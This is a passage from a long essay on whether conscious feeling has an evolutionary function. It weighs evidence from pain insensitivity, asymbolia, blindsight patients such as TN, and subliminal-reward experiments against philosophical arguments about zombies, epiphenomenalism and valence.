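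Moncoucy and colleagues take such cases as evidence that experience isn't a mere by-product, since people seek the thrill and not the brain chemistry behind it. The argument is not strong, because people who sit by a fire want warmth and give no thought to the moving molecules that warm them. An unfelt signal can also stop tracking the benefit it once did. Moths circle electric lamps because ways of steering that work under the night sky fail near a bulb, whether or not moths feel anything.

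Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry's account explains how feelings could have evolved because they helped animals survive and still lead some of them to harm. The more flexibly an animal can pursue what it values, the more ways it has to sacrifice its life for it. They give the example of someone who dies to defend an idea. Such a person may have strongly wanted to live but wanted something else more.

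## What happens to motivation when feeling is missing?

If people eat sugar and jump off cliffs because of how it feels, taking those feelings away should change what they do. A faulty gene or brain damage can remove feelings, and psychologists can flash pictures too briefly for anyone to notice them. A perfect test would remove a feeling and leave the rest of the brain's activity unchanged. None of these cases does that, so a change in behavior could come from something else that was lost along with the feeling.

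### People who never feel pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. In 2006, the geneticist James Cox and his colleagues traced one form of the condition, in three families from northern Pakistan, to the gene *SCN9A*. Nerve cells that detect injury need this gene to make a channel in their membranes, and without the channel they can't send signals.

The team examined six people with the condition, who could feel touch, warmth, cold and tickling but had never felt pain. All had bitten their lips or tongue badly in early childhood, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had had broken or infected bones, which were noticed only because the person limped or wasn't using a limb. The first case doctors had heard of was a ten-year-old street performer who pushed knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. He died at about fourteen after jumping off a roof.

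These injuries are strong evidence that people need either pain or something that normally comes with it, but they don't show which. The psychologist Ronald Melzack and the neuroscientist Patrick Wall described a Canadian woman, also born without pain, who died at 29 from infections that her doctors couldn't control. She had severe damage to her joints and spine, apparently because she didn't shift her weight when standing or turn over in her sleep. Healthy people turn over in their sleep without noticing any discomfort, so she lacked some protection that doesn't seem to depend on feeling pain, as well as any that does. The boy likewise lacked both pain and the nerve signals that would have carried information about his injuries to his brain.

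The surgeon Paul Brand treated people with leprosy, which often destroys the nerves in the hands and feet, so that patients injure themselves without noticing. His team tried to warn them without causing pain, using gloves and socks with pressure sensors that set off a sound. Patients heard the sound and often ignored it. The team then tried an electric shock to a part of the body that could still feel, but patients switched the device off whenever they wanted to do something that would trigger it.

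The sound's failure fits the motivational regress argument, which holds that a planner needs signals it can't reason away. To the patients, the sound was one more fact about their hands, and they could decide it didn't matter. But the shock hurt, and it failed too. The patients could switch it off, which people can't do with ordinary pain. Brand's team didn't try an unfelt signal that patients couldn't override, such as a glove that loosened its wearer's grip, so we can't tell from the project whether a warning has to be felt or only has to be impossible to turn off.

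### Noticing pain without minding it

People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia can still say where something hurts, but it no longer bothers them. Moncoucy and colleagues report that these patients show no distress, don't ask for the painful thing to stop and don't try to protect themselves, even from lasting damage. After a cingulotomy, an operation on the brain's anterior cingulate cortex, some people with chronic pain also report that they still know where the pain is but no longer care about it.

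Asymbolia is a better test of how missing feeling affects motivation than a faulty *SCN9A* gene, because the injury signals still reach the brain and the person still notices them. Moncoucy and colleagues conclude that the useful part of pain is its unpleasantness, because a reflex alone doesn't give a person a reason to avoid the same injury next time.

Patients with asymbolia show that detecting and locating an injury isn't enough to make someone protect themselves. The brain also has to treat the injury as bad. But the damage that causes asymbolia usually lies between the cingulate gyrus and the insular cortex, which help to process how good or bad things are for us. Drugs that act on the brain's opioid system can have a similar effect. The damage may therefore remove the brain's evaluation of the injury as well as the unpleasant feeling. If the evaluation alone makes people protect themselves,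 and the unpleasantness is a by-product of it, these patients would behave exactly as they do.

The loss seems to go beyond pain. In 1988, the neurologist Marcelo Berthier and his colleagues described six patients with asymbolia who also reacted too little to threatening gestures and spoken threats. Some philosophers think such patients have lost a general concern for their bodies, and that their indifference to pain is one result.

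To show that unpleasantness and evaluation can be separated, researchers would need to find someone who sincerely says that pain doesn't bother them but still tries as hard as anyone else to avoid it. That person's brain would be treating injuries as bad without the unpleasant feeling. If researchers never found such a person, unpleasantness and evaluation might be inseparable, or they might be the same thing.

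### Rats that had to taste the food first

In the 1990s, the psychologists Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson found that hunger often doesn't automatically make an animal work harder for food.

In one experiment, Balleine taught rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for a new kind of food. He then made them hungry and let them press the lever again without giving them food, so they could rely only on what they had already learned. The hungry rats pressed more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry. The others pressed about as much as rats that weren't hungry. Conversely, rats that had learned to press while hungry kept working for the food when they were full, unless they had already eaten it while full. Experiments with thirst and drinks gave similar results.

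A rat apparently doesn't know in advance that hunger makes food more valuable, and has to find out by eating when hungry. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that feeling connects the body's needs to the animal's plans. Hunger makes the food taste better, the rat enjoys it, and its later plans take account of how good the food is when the rat is hungry. Dickinson illustrated this with a story about a holiday in Sicily. He ate some delicious watermelon and later made himself sick by drinking too much wine. The next day he went looking for more watermelon, and didn't discover that it now disgusted him until he put it in his mouth.

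Another of their experiments tested the role of nausea. Rats learned to get two foods by two different actions, and a drug then made them ill after eating. They later tasted one food again after receiving an anti-nausea drug, and the other without it. When the rats could work for either food, though none was delivered, they worked harder for the one they had tasted with the anti-nausea drug. This suggests that the rats had to feel sick when they tasted a food again before they stopped wanting it.

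But the drug blocks the brain's nausea signals as well as any feeling of nausea, and a rat can't tell anyone what it felt. A simple computer program could behave the same way by storing a value for each food and updating it only after eating, according to how much the body needed the food at the time. Like the rats, it would go on using the old value until it ate again.

A change in need can also affect behaviour before an animal has tasted the food since the change. When rats had to do two things in a row to get food, a change in hunger immediately affected how often they did the second. It affected how often they did the first only after they had tasted the food at the new level of hunger. So if feeling does link needs to actions, it may do so mainly when an animal has to plan some way ahead.

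### Seeing without noticing

In Block's example, a thirsty patient with blindsight doesn't reach for a glass of water in the blind area of the visual field. This might suggest that we don't use information we don't feel, even when it would help us get something we want.

The monkey Helen, who learned to get around by sight without her visual cortex, is an early exception. She seemed completely blind when Humphrey first met her, a year after the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz had operated on her. Humphrey sat with her and offered treats whenever she tried to use her eyes. Within a few hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand, and within a week she was reaching for a small flashing light. Helen had some usable vision all along, but she began to use it only when Humphrey encouraged her.

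Even when Helen could get around well, she seemed unsure of herself, and when frightened she stumbled about as if in the dark. But in films of her, Humphrey noticed that she sometimes stopped in front of an obstacle and leaned one way and then the other before going round it. He takes this as a sign that she was choosing between two routes she could see, though without visual sensations. Her lack of sensations is an inference from human patients, since she couldn't report what she experienced.

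After an operation to remove a growth, Weiskrantz's patient DB said he was blind in half of his visual field. When Weiskrantz asked him to guess what was there, DB protested, but he guessed the position and shape of objects well. He was very surprised by how well he had done.

Another patient, GY, lost most of the visual cortex on one side of his brain after a traffic accident when he was eight. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Phillips (2021) quotes him saying that as a boy he "literally used to walk into lamp-posts." Yet in the laboratory, GY could sometimes tell almost perfectly which way something was moving on his blind side.

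The usual explanation is that DB and GY made no use of their remaining vision because they had no visual sensations. But DB also believed he was blind on one side, and someone who believes that has little reason to act on a hunch. Humphrey suggests that because their damage was on one side only, normal vision on the other side dominated and kept them from noticing what they could still see.

### A man who said "it's here"

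This suggestion led Humphrey to a patient known as TN. According to *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction*, two strokes, 36 days apart, destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of TN's brain when he was 52. *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input* describes a test in which researchers showed him small white circles at 64 positions on a screen. He couldn't report any of them.

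TN is best known for a walk down a corridor. According to a teaching page from Hanover College, researchers filled the corridor with obstacles but told him that it was empty and that he wouldn't need his cane. He agreed reluctantly and walked around the obstacles. His remaining vision could guide him once he was walking, but it hadn't given him the confidence to set out.

*On the bright side of blindsight* (de Gelder, Humphrey and Pegna, 2025) describes how TN responds to coloured objects, and *Blindsight colour perception opens up new questions about vision* (Young, 2025) gives some of the details. An experimenter put a red and a green Lego block on a table and asked TN to reach for the red one. He said he couldn't, because he couldn't see any blocks. When asked to try again, he looked down, said "it's here" and picked it up in one movement. With other objects, he sometimes took up to a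 minute, turning them and moving them nearer or further away, until he said that the colour suddenly "pierced" his eye. He did best with red, had difficulty with blue and couldn't pick out green.

Humphrey reports that TN claims to have no visual sensations anywhere in his visual field, but comments unprompted on what is in front of him. If this is right, people can use visual information spontaneously without any visual sensation, and DB's reluctance to guess must have had some other cause. Humphrey also cites work by the neuroscientist Takashi Isa and his colleagues suggesting that monkeys with blindsight can hold information in memory and learn new associations.

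But TN may not be an example of vision without feeling. De Gelder and colleagues write that he reported "full awareness" of the colours, and a colour that pierces your eye sounds like an experience. Perhaps he has faint experiences of colour that take a lot of effort to reach, in which case he is using something he feels.

TN does not support the claim that unfelt information goes unused, whether or not he has visual sensations. If he has none, he is a counterexample, and if he has some, his use of them is not evidence about unfelt information. He is also a single patient, and these observations were informal. A colour that takes a minute to identify would be little help in reaching for a drink or avoiding a car.

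### Does blindsight really lack feeling?

Phillips argues that TN's situation is less unusual than it sounds. He thinks people with blindsight do have conscious vision, but it is so poor and so different from normal sight that they don't describe it as seeing.

His argument relies on signal detection theory, which treats seeing as a decision based on noisy evidence. Suppose a faint line appears on half of the trials in an experiment. Without the line, the strength of the signal in a patient's visual system averages 0, but it varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. With the line, it averages 1.5 and varies just as much. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), so here d′ = 1.5. If d′ were 0, the patient couldn't tell the two situations apart.

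Now suppose the patient is cautious and says "I see it" only when the signal is above 3.5. He will say so on about 2% of the trials that contain a line, and will seem to be blind. But if the experimenter shows him two intervals, one with a line and one without, and asks which had the line, he only has to pick the stronger signal, and he will be right about 86% of the time (the numbers are illustrative). His answers would look like vision without awareness, though he might have had a faint experience of the line every time.

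Other research gives some support to Phillips's view:

- Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, first obtained the usual blindsight results with a patient called GR. A further experiment suggested that GR's vision was not unconscious after all.
- *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* describes eight patients who were blind in part of their visual field because of brain damage. All eight reported seeing or sensing something there at least occasionally, and four did so on more than 10% of trials.
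- In *Generalisation of training-induced recovery in occipital stroke* (2026), patients' performance in the blind area was closely related to how often they reported awareness. Six months of training increased how often they reported it, though still to less than half of the trials.
- People with normal sight can be overcautious too. According to *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, people who said they hadn't noticed an unexpected object could still, as a group, guess its position, colour and shape better than chance.

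The evidence from DB is harder to interpret. Scientific American's *Blindsight* reports that he detected certain patterns better in his blind area than in his good one, and better than six people his age with normal sight, which is hard to explain if his vision there is simply worse. But Phillips notes that metal clips in DB's brain prevented researchers from mapping the damage carefully, so some of his visual cortex might have survived.

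If Phillips is right, the thirsty patient who doesn't reach for the water sees it faintly but doesn't trust that impression. People with normal vision don't usually act on such faint impressions either. Blindsight would then show that people need fairly good evidence before they act, which is true whether or not feelings affect behavior.

### Working harder for hidden coins

Researchers can also hide information from people whose brains are undamaged. In *How the brain translates money into force* (Pessiglione et al., 2007), people squeezed a handgrip to win money. Before each squeeze, they saw a picture of a penny or a pound coin for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds, followed by another picture that masked it (Bownds, 2007, *Neuroimaging of Subliminal Motivation*). They could report which coin they had seen only when it appeared for 100 milliseconds, but they squeezed harder for the pound even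 when they couldn't report it. The hidden coins also affected their sweating and brain activity. One of the researchers, in Scitizen's *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, describes the hidden coins as working in the same way as the visible ones, "but much less efficient."

Hidden coins had a small effect in another experiment too. In *The effect of subliminal incentives on goal-directed eye movements* (Hinze, Uslu and colleagues, 2021), 38 people looked back and forth between the centre of a screen and as many surrounding circles as they could in eight seconds. The more circles they reached, the larger the share of a coin they won. When they could see the coin clearly, they made 4% more eye movements for 50 cents than for 1 cent. When the coin appeared for only 17 milliseconds, the difference was about 0.9%.

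However, when Hinze and colleagues tested each person separately, 23 of the 38 could identify the supposedly hidden 17-millisecond coins better than chance. The other 15 still moved their eyes more often for the larger coin. A second experiment, with 16 people and fainter coins that none of them could identify, gave the same result. Clearly visible coins had no significant effect on the number of eye movements in that experiment, though they made the movements faster. If hidden coins have the same effects as visible ones, only weaker, they shouldn't affect something that visible ones don't. With so few people, chance may explain part of the pattern.

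In *Motivational goal-priming with or without awareness produces faster and stronger force exertion* (Takarada and Nozaki, 2018), people saw words about effort, followed by positive words. They then gripped harder, whether the effort words were barely or fully visible. But the positive words were always visible, so people consciously perceived something pleasant in both cases.

In all of these studies, the people already knew what to do and had agreed to do it. The hidden coin affected only how hard they tried. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass* points out that nobody knows whether hidden rewards would have this effect if people had to learn the task. It also describes an experiment in which former opioid addicts pressed a lever for very small doses of morphine that they said they couldn't feel. This is closer to our question because it concerns pleasure, not just sight. But the former addicts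 may have had faint feelings that they didn't think worth reporting, as Phillips believes of people with blindsight.

#### Hidden faces and a drink

In 2005, Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger published an experiment on whether faces shown too briefly to notice could change how much people wanted a drink. Participants judged whether a series of faces were male or female. Just before each one, a happy or angry face appeared for about a sixtieth of a second. Thirsty participants then poured and drank more of a fruit drink if these hidden faces had been happy than if they had been angry. In a second experiment, thirsty participants were also willing to pay more for the drink after happy faces. The hidden faces had no such effect on people who weren't thirsty, and nobody reported any change in mood.

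Winkielman and Berridge think the faces caused an emotional reaction that people didn't feel. The experiment is one of the better pieces of evidence that this can happen, because the faces changed what people wanted and not just how accurately they guessed. But the faces only had this effect on thirsty people, who presumably felt their thirst. The faces might also have made the drink taste better, in which case people drank more because of something they did feel.

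### Learning from hidden symbols

If hidden rewards can make us try harder, perhaps hidden signs can teach us what to do. Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) tested this with 20 people in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*. On each trial, an abstract symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two masking pictures. The person then made either a safe choice, which won nothing, or a risky one. The risky choice won £1 after some symbols, lost £1 after others, and won or lost nothing after the rest. The researchers told people to follow their intuition.

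A standard way to model this kind of learning gives each symbol a value and updates it after each risky choice:

**new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)**

The term in brackets is called the prediction error. If the learning rate is 0.1 and a symbol starts with a value of 0, a £1 win raises its value to 0.10, and a second £1 win raises it to 0.19. The equation has no term for feeling, and activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, followed the equation's predictions.

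By the end of Pessiglione and colleagues' experiment, people were making the right choice 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and had won £7.50 on average. They seemed not to have seen the masked symbols, since they were right only 48% of the time when asked whether two of them were the same or different. Pessiglione and colleagues also left out two people who could describe parts of the symbols and had won unusually large amounts. The researchers say that people who saw the symbols clearly would have learned the best choices within one or two trials, so even if hidden learning is real, it is much worse than ordinary learning.

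Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found that people could learn from hidden symbols, but only if they paid attention to where the symbols appeared.

#### Attempts to repeat the result

Later experiments by Lina Skora and her colleagues have mostly contradicted the 2008 result. *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (Skora, Yeomans and colleagues, 2021) reports two of them. The first was a more sensitive version of the 2008 experiment, and it found no learning. The second hid the symbols in a different way, so that a symbol could stay on the screen until the reward came, and used a reward like food or drink instead of money. Again, people didn't learn. The team used statistics that can distinguish evidence against an effect from a mere lack of evidence for it, and found evidence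 against learning. They then tried to repeat the 2008 study according to a plan published in advance. FORRT's *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists this attempt as failed.

Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, tested whether people could use what they had already learned about symbols when the symbols were hidden. They recruited 38 people and analysed about 25. When the symbols were in plain view, people quickly learned which to approach and which to avoid, with a d′ of 2.90. When the symbols were hidden, d′ was 0.03. The researchers then hid the symbols that people had learned in plain view, and d′ dropped to −0.26, which wasn't significantly different from 0, so people couldn't act on what they had learned.

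We often think of habits as unconscious, so we might expect them to survive when feeling is missing. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, trained people for 400 trials to take or pass up ice creams, each paired with a particular symbol. The researchers then changed which ice creams were worth points, so the habit was still correct for some symbols, but for others people had to do the opposite. The table shows how often the 75 people in the analysis chose correctly.

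| What happened to the ice cream | Correct choice | Symbol visible | Symbol hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still worth taking | Take (the habit) | 86% | 46% |
| Still not worth taking | Pass (the habit) | 86% | 56% |
| No longer worth taking | Pass (against the habit) | 67% | 56% |
| Now worth taking | Take (against the habit) | 54% | 44% |

When people could see the symbols, they made more mistakes if the correct choice went against their habit. When the symbols were hidden, it made no difference whether the habit was correct, and people passed slightly more often than they took. So the hidden symbols triggered neither the habit nor the sensible choice.

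#### Why did the results differ?

The people in the 2008 study may have seen more than the researchers realised. In the awareness test, they had to compare two symbols shown three seconds apart, which is harder than noticing a useful fragment of one. Skora and her colleagues checked awareness after every choice. They asked whether the symbol was symmetrical and whether the person had any confidence in the answer, and they discarded the trial if the person was both correct and confident.

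This stricter check removed 17% of the hidden trials in the 2024 experiment, probably including many in which the brain had responded most strongly to the symbol. The remaining trials may show only that weak signals teach people little. This problem is hard to avoid with masked pictures, because whatever makes a picture harder to experience usually makes it harder for the brain to process too.

People in these experiments also saw the coins, tokens or points they had won, and presumably felt pleased. Only the symbol was hidden. So the experiments test whether people have to be aware of a symbol to learn from it, but not whether they have to enjoy a reward to work for it, which is what matters for the idea that feelings give animals the will to survive.

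### What does this evidence allow us to conclude?

Signals that people can't report seem to affect behavior mostly by adjusting something people are already doing. TN steered around the obstacles once he had agreed to walk, and hidden coins made people grip a little harder in a task they had already accepted. There is much less evidence that such signals can start an action, help someone learn a new one or guide a choice between two. The best evidence that they can comes from the 2008 experiment, but attempts to repeat it have failed. We would expect this pattern if experience helped animals decide what to do.

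We would also expect motivation to disappear along with feeling if experience did nothing and strong signals affected behaviour more than weak ones. A missing nerve signal, a damaged cortex and a masked picture all reduce the information that reaches the rest of the brain. In asymbolia, the information about the injury arrives, but the brain no longer treats it as important. In every case, the motivation disappears along with brain activity that could explain it without the feeling.

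The evidence allows us to say that motivation depends heavily on brain activity that normally comes with feeling. An animal without that activity would be in serious trouble, as the children who bit through their tongues show. This is a good reason to reject the idea that pain signals and the brain's evaluation of them are useless, but people who call experience a by-product can reject that idea too.

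A better experiment would give people the same amount of information with and without awareness. Patients with blindsight on one side would be good candidates. On the traditional view, they can perform well on that side with no awareness, whereas with masked pictures awareness and performance usually decline together. Researchers could dim the objects on a patient's good side until he guessed equally well about both sides, then test whether he reached for a drink more readily on one side. If he reached only on the good side, a difference in information could not explain it. The explanation would have to be the experience or whatever the brain does to produce it, and an epiphenomenalist could still choose the brain process.

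## Do these accounts explain experience itself?

An epiphenomenalist could credit any experimental result to the brain process rather than the feeling that comes with it. But even people who think that feelings affect behaviour have a similar complaint about evolutionary accounts of consciousness. Such an account explains how an ability, such as learning about new things or weighing food against danger, helps an animal survive. Because humans have experiences when they use the ability, its benefits are counted as benefits of experience. But the account explains only the ability, while experience is assumed.

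*Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* (Flanagan and Polger, 1995) bases its version of this objection on conscious inessentialism, the thesis that no intelligent activity has to involve experience. Flanagan and Polger distinguish informational sensitivity from experiential sensitivity. A smoke detector is informationally sensitive to smoke because it registers the smoke and responds. A person who smells the smoke is also experientially sensitive to it. The question is then why evolution produced animals that feel, if informational sensitivity alone could have made our ancestors as clever as we are. Flanagan and Polger also ask whether zombie hominids, which would have lacked experience, once competed with our ancestors and lost, and if there weren't any, why not.

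Intelligent life in general might not need experience while our kind does, just as cars in general don't need petrol but many won't run without it. Flanagan and Polger suspect that consciousness does help people learn, but they object that nobody has explained why evolution used it to solve our ancestors' problems.

David Chalmers separates the "easy" problems of consciousness from the hard problem. As Fitch and colleagues summarise it, the easy problems are to explain what the brain does when it tells colours apart, directs attention or recalls a memory. The hard problem is to explain why doing these things comes with any experience. Appealing to survival value doesn't obviously help. If telling ripe fruit from unripe fruit kept our ancestors alive, that explains why they could do it, but we can still ask why the fruit looked like anything to them.

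### Could zombies invent the word "dream"?

The philosopher Todd Moody tried to find something that zombies couldn't do. Flanagan and Polger describe his thought experiment about another planet whose people behave much as we do but have never experienced anything. Moody accepted that a zombie who grew up among us could pick up our words for dreams and pain. But he thought a planet of zombies would never invent such words, because they would have no such experiences to name.

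Flanagan and Polger answer with a story in which the zombies sometimes walk into trees, so their neighbours start shouting warnings. The zombies come to say that someone "sees" a tree when that person's eyes point the right way. At night the speech centres in their brains stay active while they recharge, and in the morning they report the strange stories that this activity produced, which they call "dreams". Flanagan and Polger think this is extremely unlikely, but not impossible.

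The exchange matters because talking is behaviour. If people talk about pain because they feel it, then experience has at least one effect, and epiphenomenalism is false. The story shows that the same words could have had another origin, but that is weak evidence about the origin of ours. The obvious explanation of why people say that something hurts is still that it hurts. Even so, an effect on what people say does not show that feeling pain had a survival advantage that could explain why animals have felt it for hundreds of millions of years, if they have.

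### A damage alarm that need not hurt

In 1990, Dennett asked why pain has to hurt so much when a loud bell in the mind's ear might have worked instead. Even an imagined bell is an experience, though. Flanagan and Polger go further and ask why evolution didn't simply connect sensors for heat and imminent blood loss to the right movements.

Simple connections of that kind wouldn't do everything pain does. Newen and Montemayor argue that pain is most useful after the reflex, because it makes you protect the injured hand and lets you learn from a single injury. But we can describe an unfelt alarm that does these things too. It would stay on until the hand healed, make every plan that involved using the hand less attractive, and store a record of what caused the injury. It would also need to resist being switched off, since Paul Brand's patients ignored the warning sounds from their gloves and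 turned off the electric shocks. Someone who thinks hurting has a function has to explain what it does that this alarm wouldn't.

Flanagan and Polger treat pleasure in the same way. A male luna moth will fly for miles towards a female after detecting the chemicals she releases. Although lust seems useful because animals that want sex have more offspring, they see no reason to think that a smell that aroused lust in the moth would work better than a sensor that detected the chemicals without any feeling.

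### A workspace that shares unfelt information

The same objection applies to accounts based on sharing information. One common idea, which resembles global workspace theory, is that the brain does many things at once and uses the stream of consciousness to send only the most important information to a control centre. Flanagan and Polger accept that this might be a good way to avoid overloading the centre, but they say it doesn't explain why the information is conscious, since computers also pass selected information around.

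Similarly, we can describe how a vole's brain broadcasts a rustle in the grass, and how the vole then runs for the nearest hole, without mentioning how the rustle sounds to the vole. Mikhalevich points out that broadcasting makes information access conscious, but that whether the animal also feels anything is a further question. She accepts that broadcasting probably helped animals, but says experience could be a by-product of it. She thinks unlimited associative learning has the same problem, because Ginsburg and Jablonka use workspace theory to explain how it works.

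Some people think flexible learning requires awareness, and that animals need such learning because inborn reactions can't prepare them for the particular dangers of the place where they live. Flanagan and Polger reply that computers learn without awareness and that people often do too. The point about people looks weaker now than it did in 1995, because in most of the later experiments people couldn't learn what to do from symbols they hadn't consciously seen. The experiments don't affect the point about computers, but that point concerns what is possible in principle. It doesn't show that our ancestors' brains, which no engineer could redesign, could have learned flexibly without awareness.

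### Does it help a thought to be conscious?

Rosenthal (2008), in *Consciousness and its function*, argues that thoughts and desires gain very little from being conscious. Being awake and aware of its surroundings is obviously useful to an animal, but he treats that as a separate question. A person who is wide awake also has thoughts and desires that aren't conscious, so we can ask what a thought can do only when it is conscious.

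Many people would answer that conscious thinking is more rational. Rosenthal disagrees, for several reasons. Solutions to problems often just come to us, which suggests that we worked them out without being aware of it. He also cites experiments by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues, who found that people made better simple purchases when they deliberated consciously, but better complicated ones when they didn't. (Other psychologists have since had trouble repeating this result.)

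His theoretical argument doesn't depend on those experiments. Suppose you believe it is raining, want to stay dry and pick up an umbrella. This is rational because your belief and desire fit the action and cause it. Rosenthal thinks all of this could be true even if you weren't aware of the belief and desire.

The psychologist Edmund Rolls suggested that we need to be aware of the steps in a long chain of reasoning to find a mistake in it. Rosenthal replies that a false step will usually conflict with something else we believe, and that this conflict can lead us to the mistake. He accepts that people do sums better when they think consciously. But we learn arithmetic by putting its rules into words, and he thinks that using words explains both why the sums go better and why the thoughts are conscious.

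Rosenthal suggests how we could have come to have conscious thoughts even if they have no special use. On his account, our ancestors began to explain what other people said and did by attributing thoughts and desires to them, which helped people get on with one another. They then explained their own behaviour in the same way, and with practice this became so automatic that they seemed to be directly aware of their own thoughts. On Rosenthal's theory, a thought is conscious when its owner is aware of it in this direct way, and the directness is a by-product of a useful skill. He thinks that a thought's being conscious may have effects, so he isn't an epiphenomenalist, but that these effects are too small and varied for selection to have favoured it.

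Rosenthal deliberately leaves perceptions and sensations out of his argument, so it doesn't apply to hunger or pain, which the popular chain of reasoning relies on. His argument also depends on what "conscious" means. On Block's reading of the drill example, you experience a noise before you notice that you are hearing it. Someone who accepts that reading could agree that being aware of our thoughts adds little, and still believe that having experiences is useful. But Rosenthal's question is also worth asking about pain, because a state that registers an injury can be useful for reasons other than its painfulness.

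### What if pleasure can be unfelt?

Accounts based on pleasure and pain seem better able to answer the objection, because it is hard to imagine pain that nobody feels. Whether they are depends on whether valence is always felt. Carruthers (2018) compares the hedonic theory that valence is a quality of experience with the representational theory that it represents how good or bad something is. He thinks the representational theory is more plausible, and in *On Valence* he also prefers it to Birch's view that valence is a command.

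If Carruthers is right, an animal might have valence without feeling anything. The philosophy blog post *Pleasure and Desire* gives a possible example. When people eat sugar and fat, their gut sends reward signals to regions deep in the brain, and the post treats these signals as unconscious pleasure. A supporter of the hedonic theory would reply that a signal nobody feels is not pleasure, but would still be conceding that an unfelt signal can act as a reward.

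Whether we conclude that sea slugs feel depends partly on which theory we accept. Mikhalevich describes a circuit in slugs and their relatives that labels what they sense as rewarding or unpleasant, directs them towards it or away from it, and strengthens their memory of it. Feinberg and Mallatt suspect that the circuit has too few neurons to produce feelings. If the circuit's labels are a kind of valence and the hedonic theory is right, the slugs feel, however few neurons they have. Under the representational theory, they may choose by value without any experience.

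Mikhalevich asks what we could conclude about experience if we knew that selection had favoured valence. That depends on how valence and experience are related.

| Relationship | What follows for experience |
|---|---|
| Valence is a felt quality | Every animal with valence has experience, but someone still has to show that the feeling contributes to what valence does |
| Valence can exist unfelt, and it causes experience | Experience is a by-product of selection for valence |
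| Experience causes valence | Experience is an adaptation, though it is hard to see how a representation of value could depend on it in this way |
| Valence and experience each contribute to the same task, such as choosing | Experience may be an adaptation, if selection favoured its contribution |

Mikhalevich thinks that selection for valence need not be selection for feeling, even if valence is always felt (first row), because a feature can always accompany a trait without helping. Her imaginary birds all had blue feathers, although the colour made no difference to flight. We could check this by supposing that the feathers were red and asking whether the birds would fly as well. The same test for pain requires supposing that an injury felt different while everything else stayed the same. Some philosophers think this is possible, and others think it makes no sense.

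Experience might also have begun as a by-product of valence and later become useful, perhaps for complicated decisions. Gould and Vrba call such a trait an exaptation. A speculation Mikhalevich mentions could support this idea. Feeling something as good or bad might let an animal learn things about its value that it couldn't learn otherwise.

Evidence from people hasn't settled whether valence can be unfelt. Moods often affect people's judgements without their realising it, but Mikhalevich notes that failing to recognise a feeling is different from not having one, so those moods may still be felt. You can feel irritable all morning without realising that you are irritable until somebody tells you.

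### Can we subtract experience and keep everything else?

Dennett thought the objection rested on a mistake he called a fallacy of subtraction. Dennett (1995), *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, compares consciousness to health. Suppose a philosopher defends "health inessentialism", the thesis that an unhealthy creature could in principle do anything a healthy person does, such as swim the English Channel. The philosopher then wonders what health is for. This puzzle arises only if health is an extra ingredient that we could remove while every organ went on working perfectly. But we call people healthy when their organs work well, and Dennett thought consciousness was similar, consisting of many abilities that arose for many different reasons.

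According to Dennett, an insect may have sensors connected directly to its movements, but a human brain can overrule such connections. When you burn your hand, the alarm competes with your other plans. This struggle has many effects, such as remembering the burn, complaining about it, dreading the next one, and perhaps wanting revenge on whoever left the stove on. Dennett holds that the painfulness of pain consists in all these effects and their further effects.

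Dennett invented the word "zimbo" for a zombie that can keep track of its own internal states. A zombie that behaves exactly as we do would have to be a zimbo, since it would need to answer questions about what its pain was like and how it felt about its last answer. It would be as reluctant as we are to touch a hot stove, and it would wonder why pain has to hurt. Dennett says that people who find zombies easy to imagine usually imagine something simpler. His students, for example, tended to suppose that zombies would pull their hands off the stove but wouldn't be upset by the memory.

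Dennett concluded that if biologists can explain how zimboes evolved from simpler creatures, they have answered every real question about why consciousness evolved. He accepted that luna moths probably feel no lust, and thought that only more complicated animals do. He continued to hold that experience and function go together, and later defended this view with the psychologist Michael Cohen in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*.

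Dennett's comparison with health illustrates his view well but doesn't establish it. Once we know that someone's heart, lungs and other organs all work well, there is nothing left to ask about whether that person is healthy. People persuaded by the missing-function objection think there is something left to ask about pain, namely how it feels. Dennett's warning about imagination is more useful against them. The unfelt alarm that guards an injured hand is easy to believe in when described briefly. If we add that it disturbs your sleep, spoils your concentration, makes you groan and leaves you frightened of stoves, it becomes much harder to be sure that it doesn't hurt.

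### What if the feeling is the brain process?

Many philosophers and scientists would answer the objection by saying that a pain is a process in the brain. This would solve a puzzle described in *The Mind-Evolution Problem* (Gutfreund, 2018). If neurons are enough to cause everything an animal does, its feelings seem to have nothing left to cause. But if a pain is the neural process that keeps you off your injured leg, then the pain itself keeps you off the leg, and its function is the function of that process.

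This also answers one kind of zombie argument. In *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, Robinson, Maley and Piccinini distinguish two sorts of zombie. A physical duplicate is the same as a conscious person in every physical detail. A functional duplicate behaves like a conscious person but may be made of quite different parts, as a robot might. If experience is a brain process, there can't be a physical duplicate without experience, as Flanagan and Polger recognise. A robot could still do the same things by other means, but that wouldn't make our pain useless, just as an artificial heart's ability to pump blood doesn't mean that real hearts have no function.

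Gutfreund argues that the identity view detaches consciousness from evolutionary theory, because selection acts on what animals do, whether or not we can also describe some of their neural processes as feelings. This seems too strong. Selection also acts on hearts whether or not anyone describes them as hearts, and evolutionary theory still explains why hearts exist. If pain is a certain neural process, then an evolutionary explanation of that process is also an explanation of pain.

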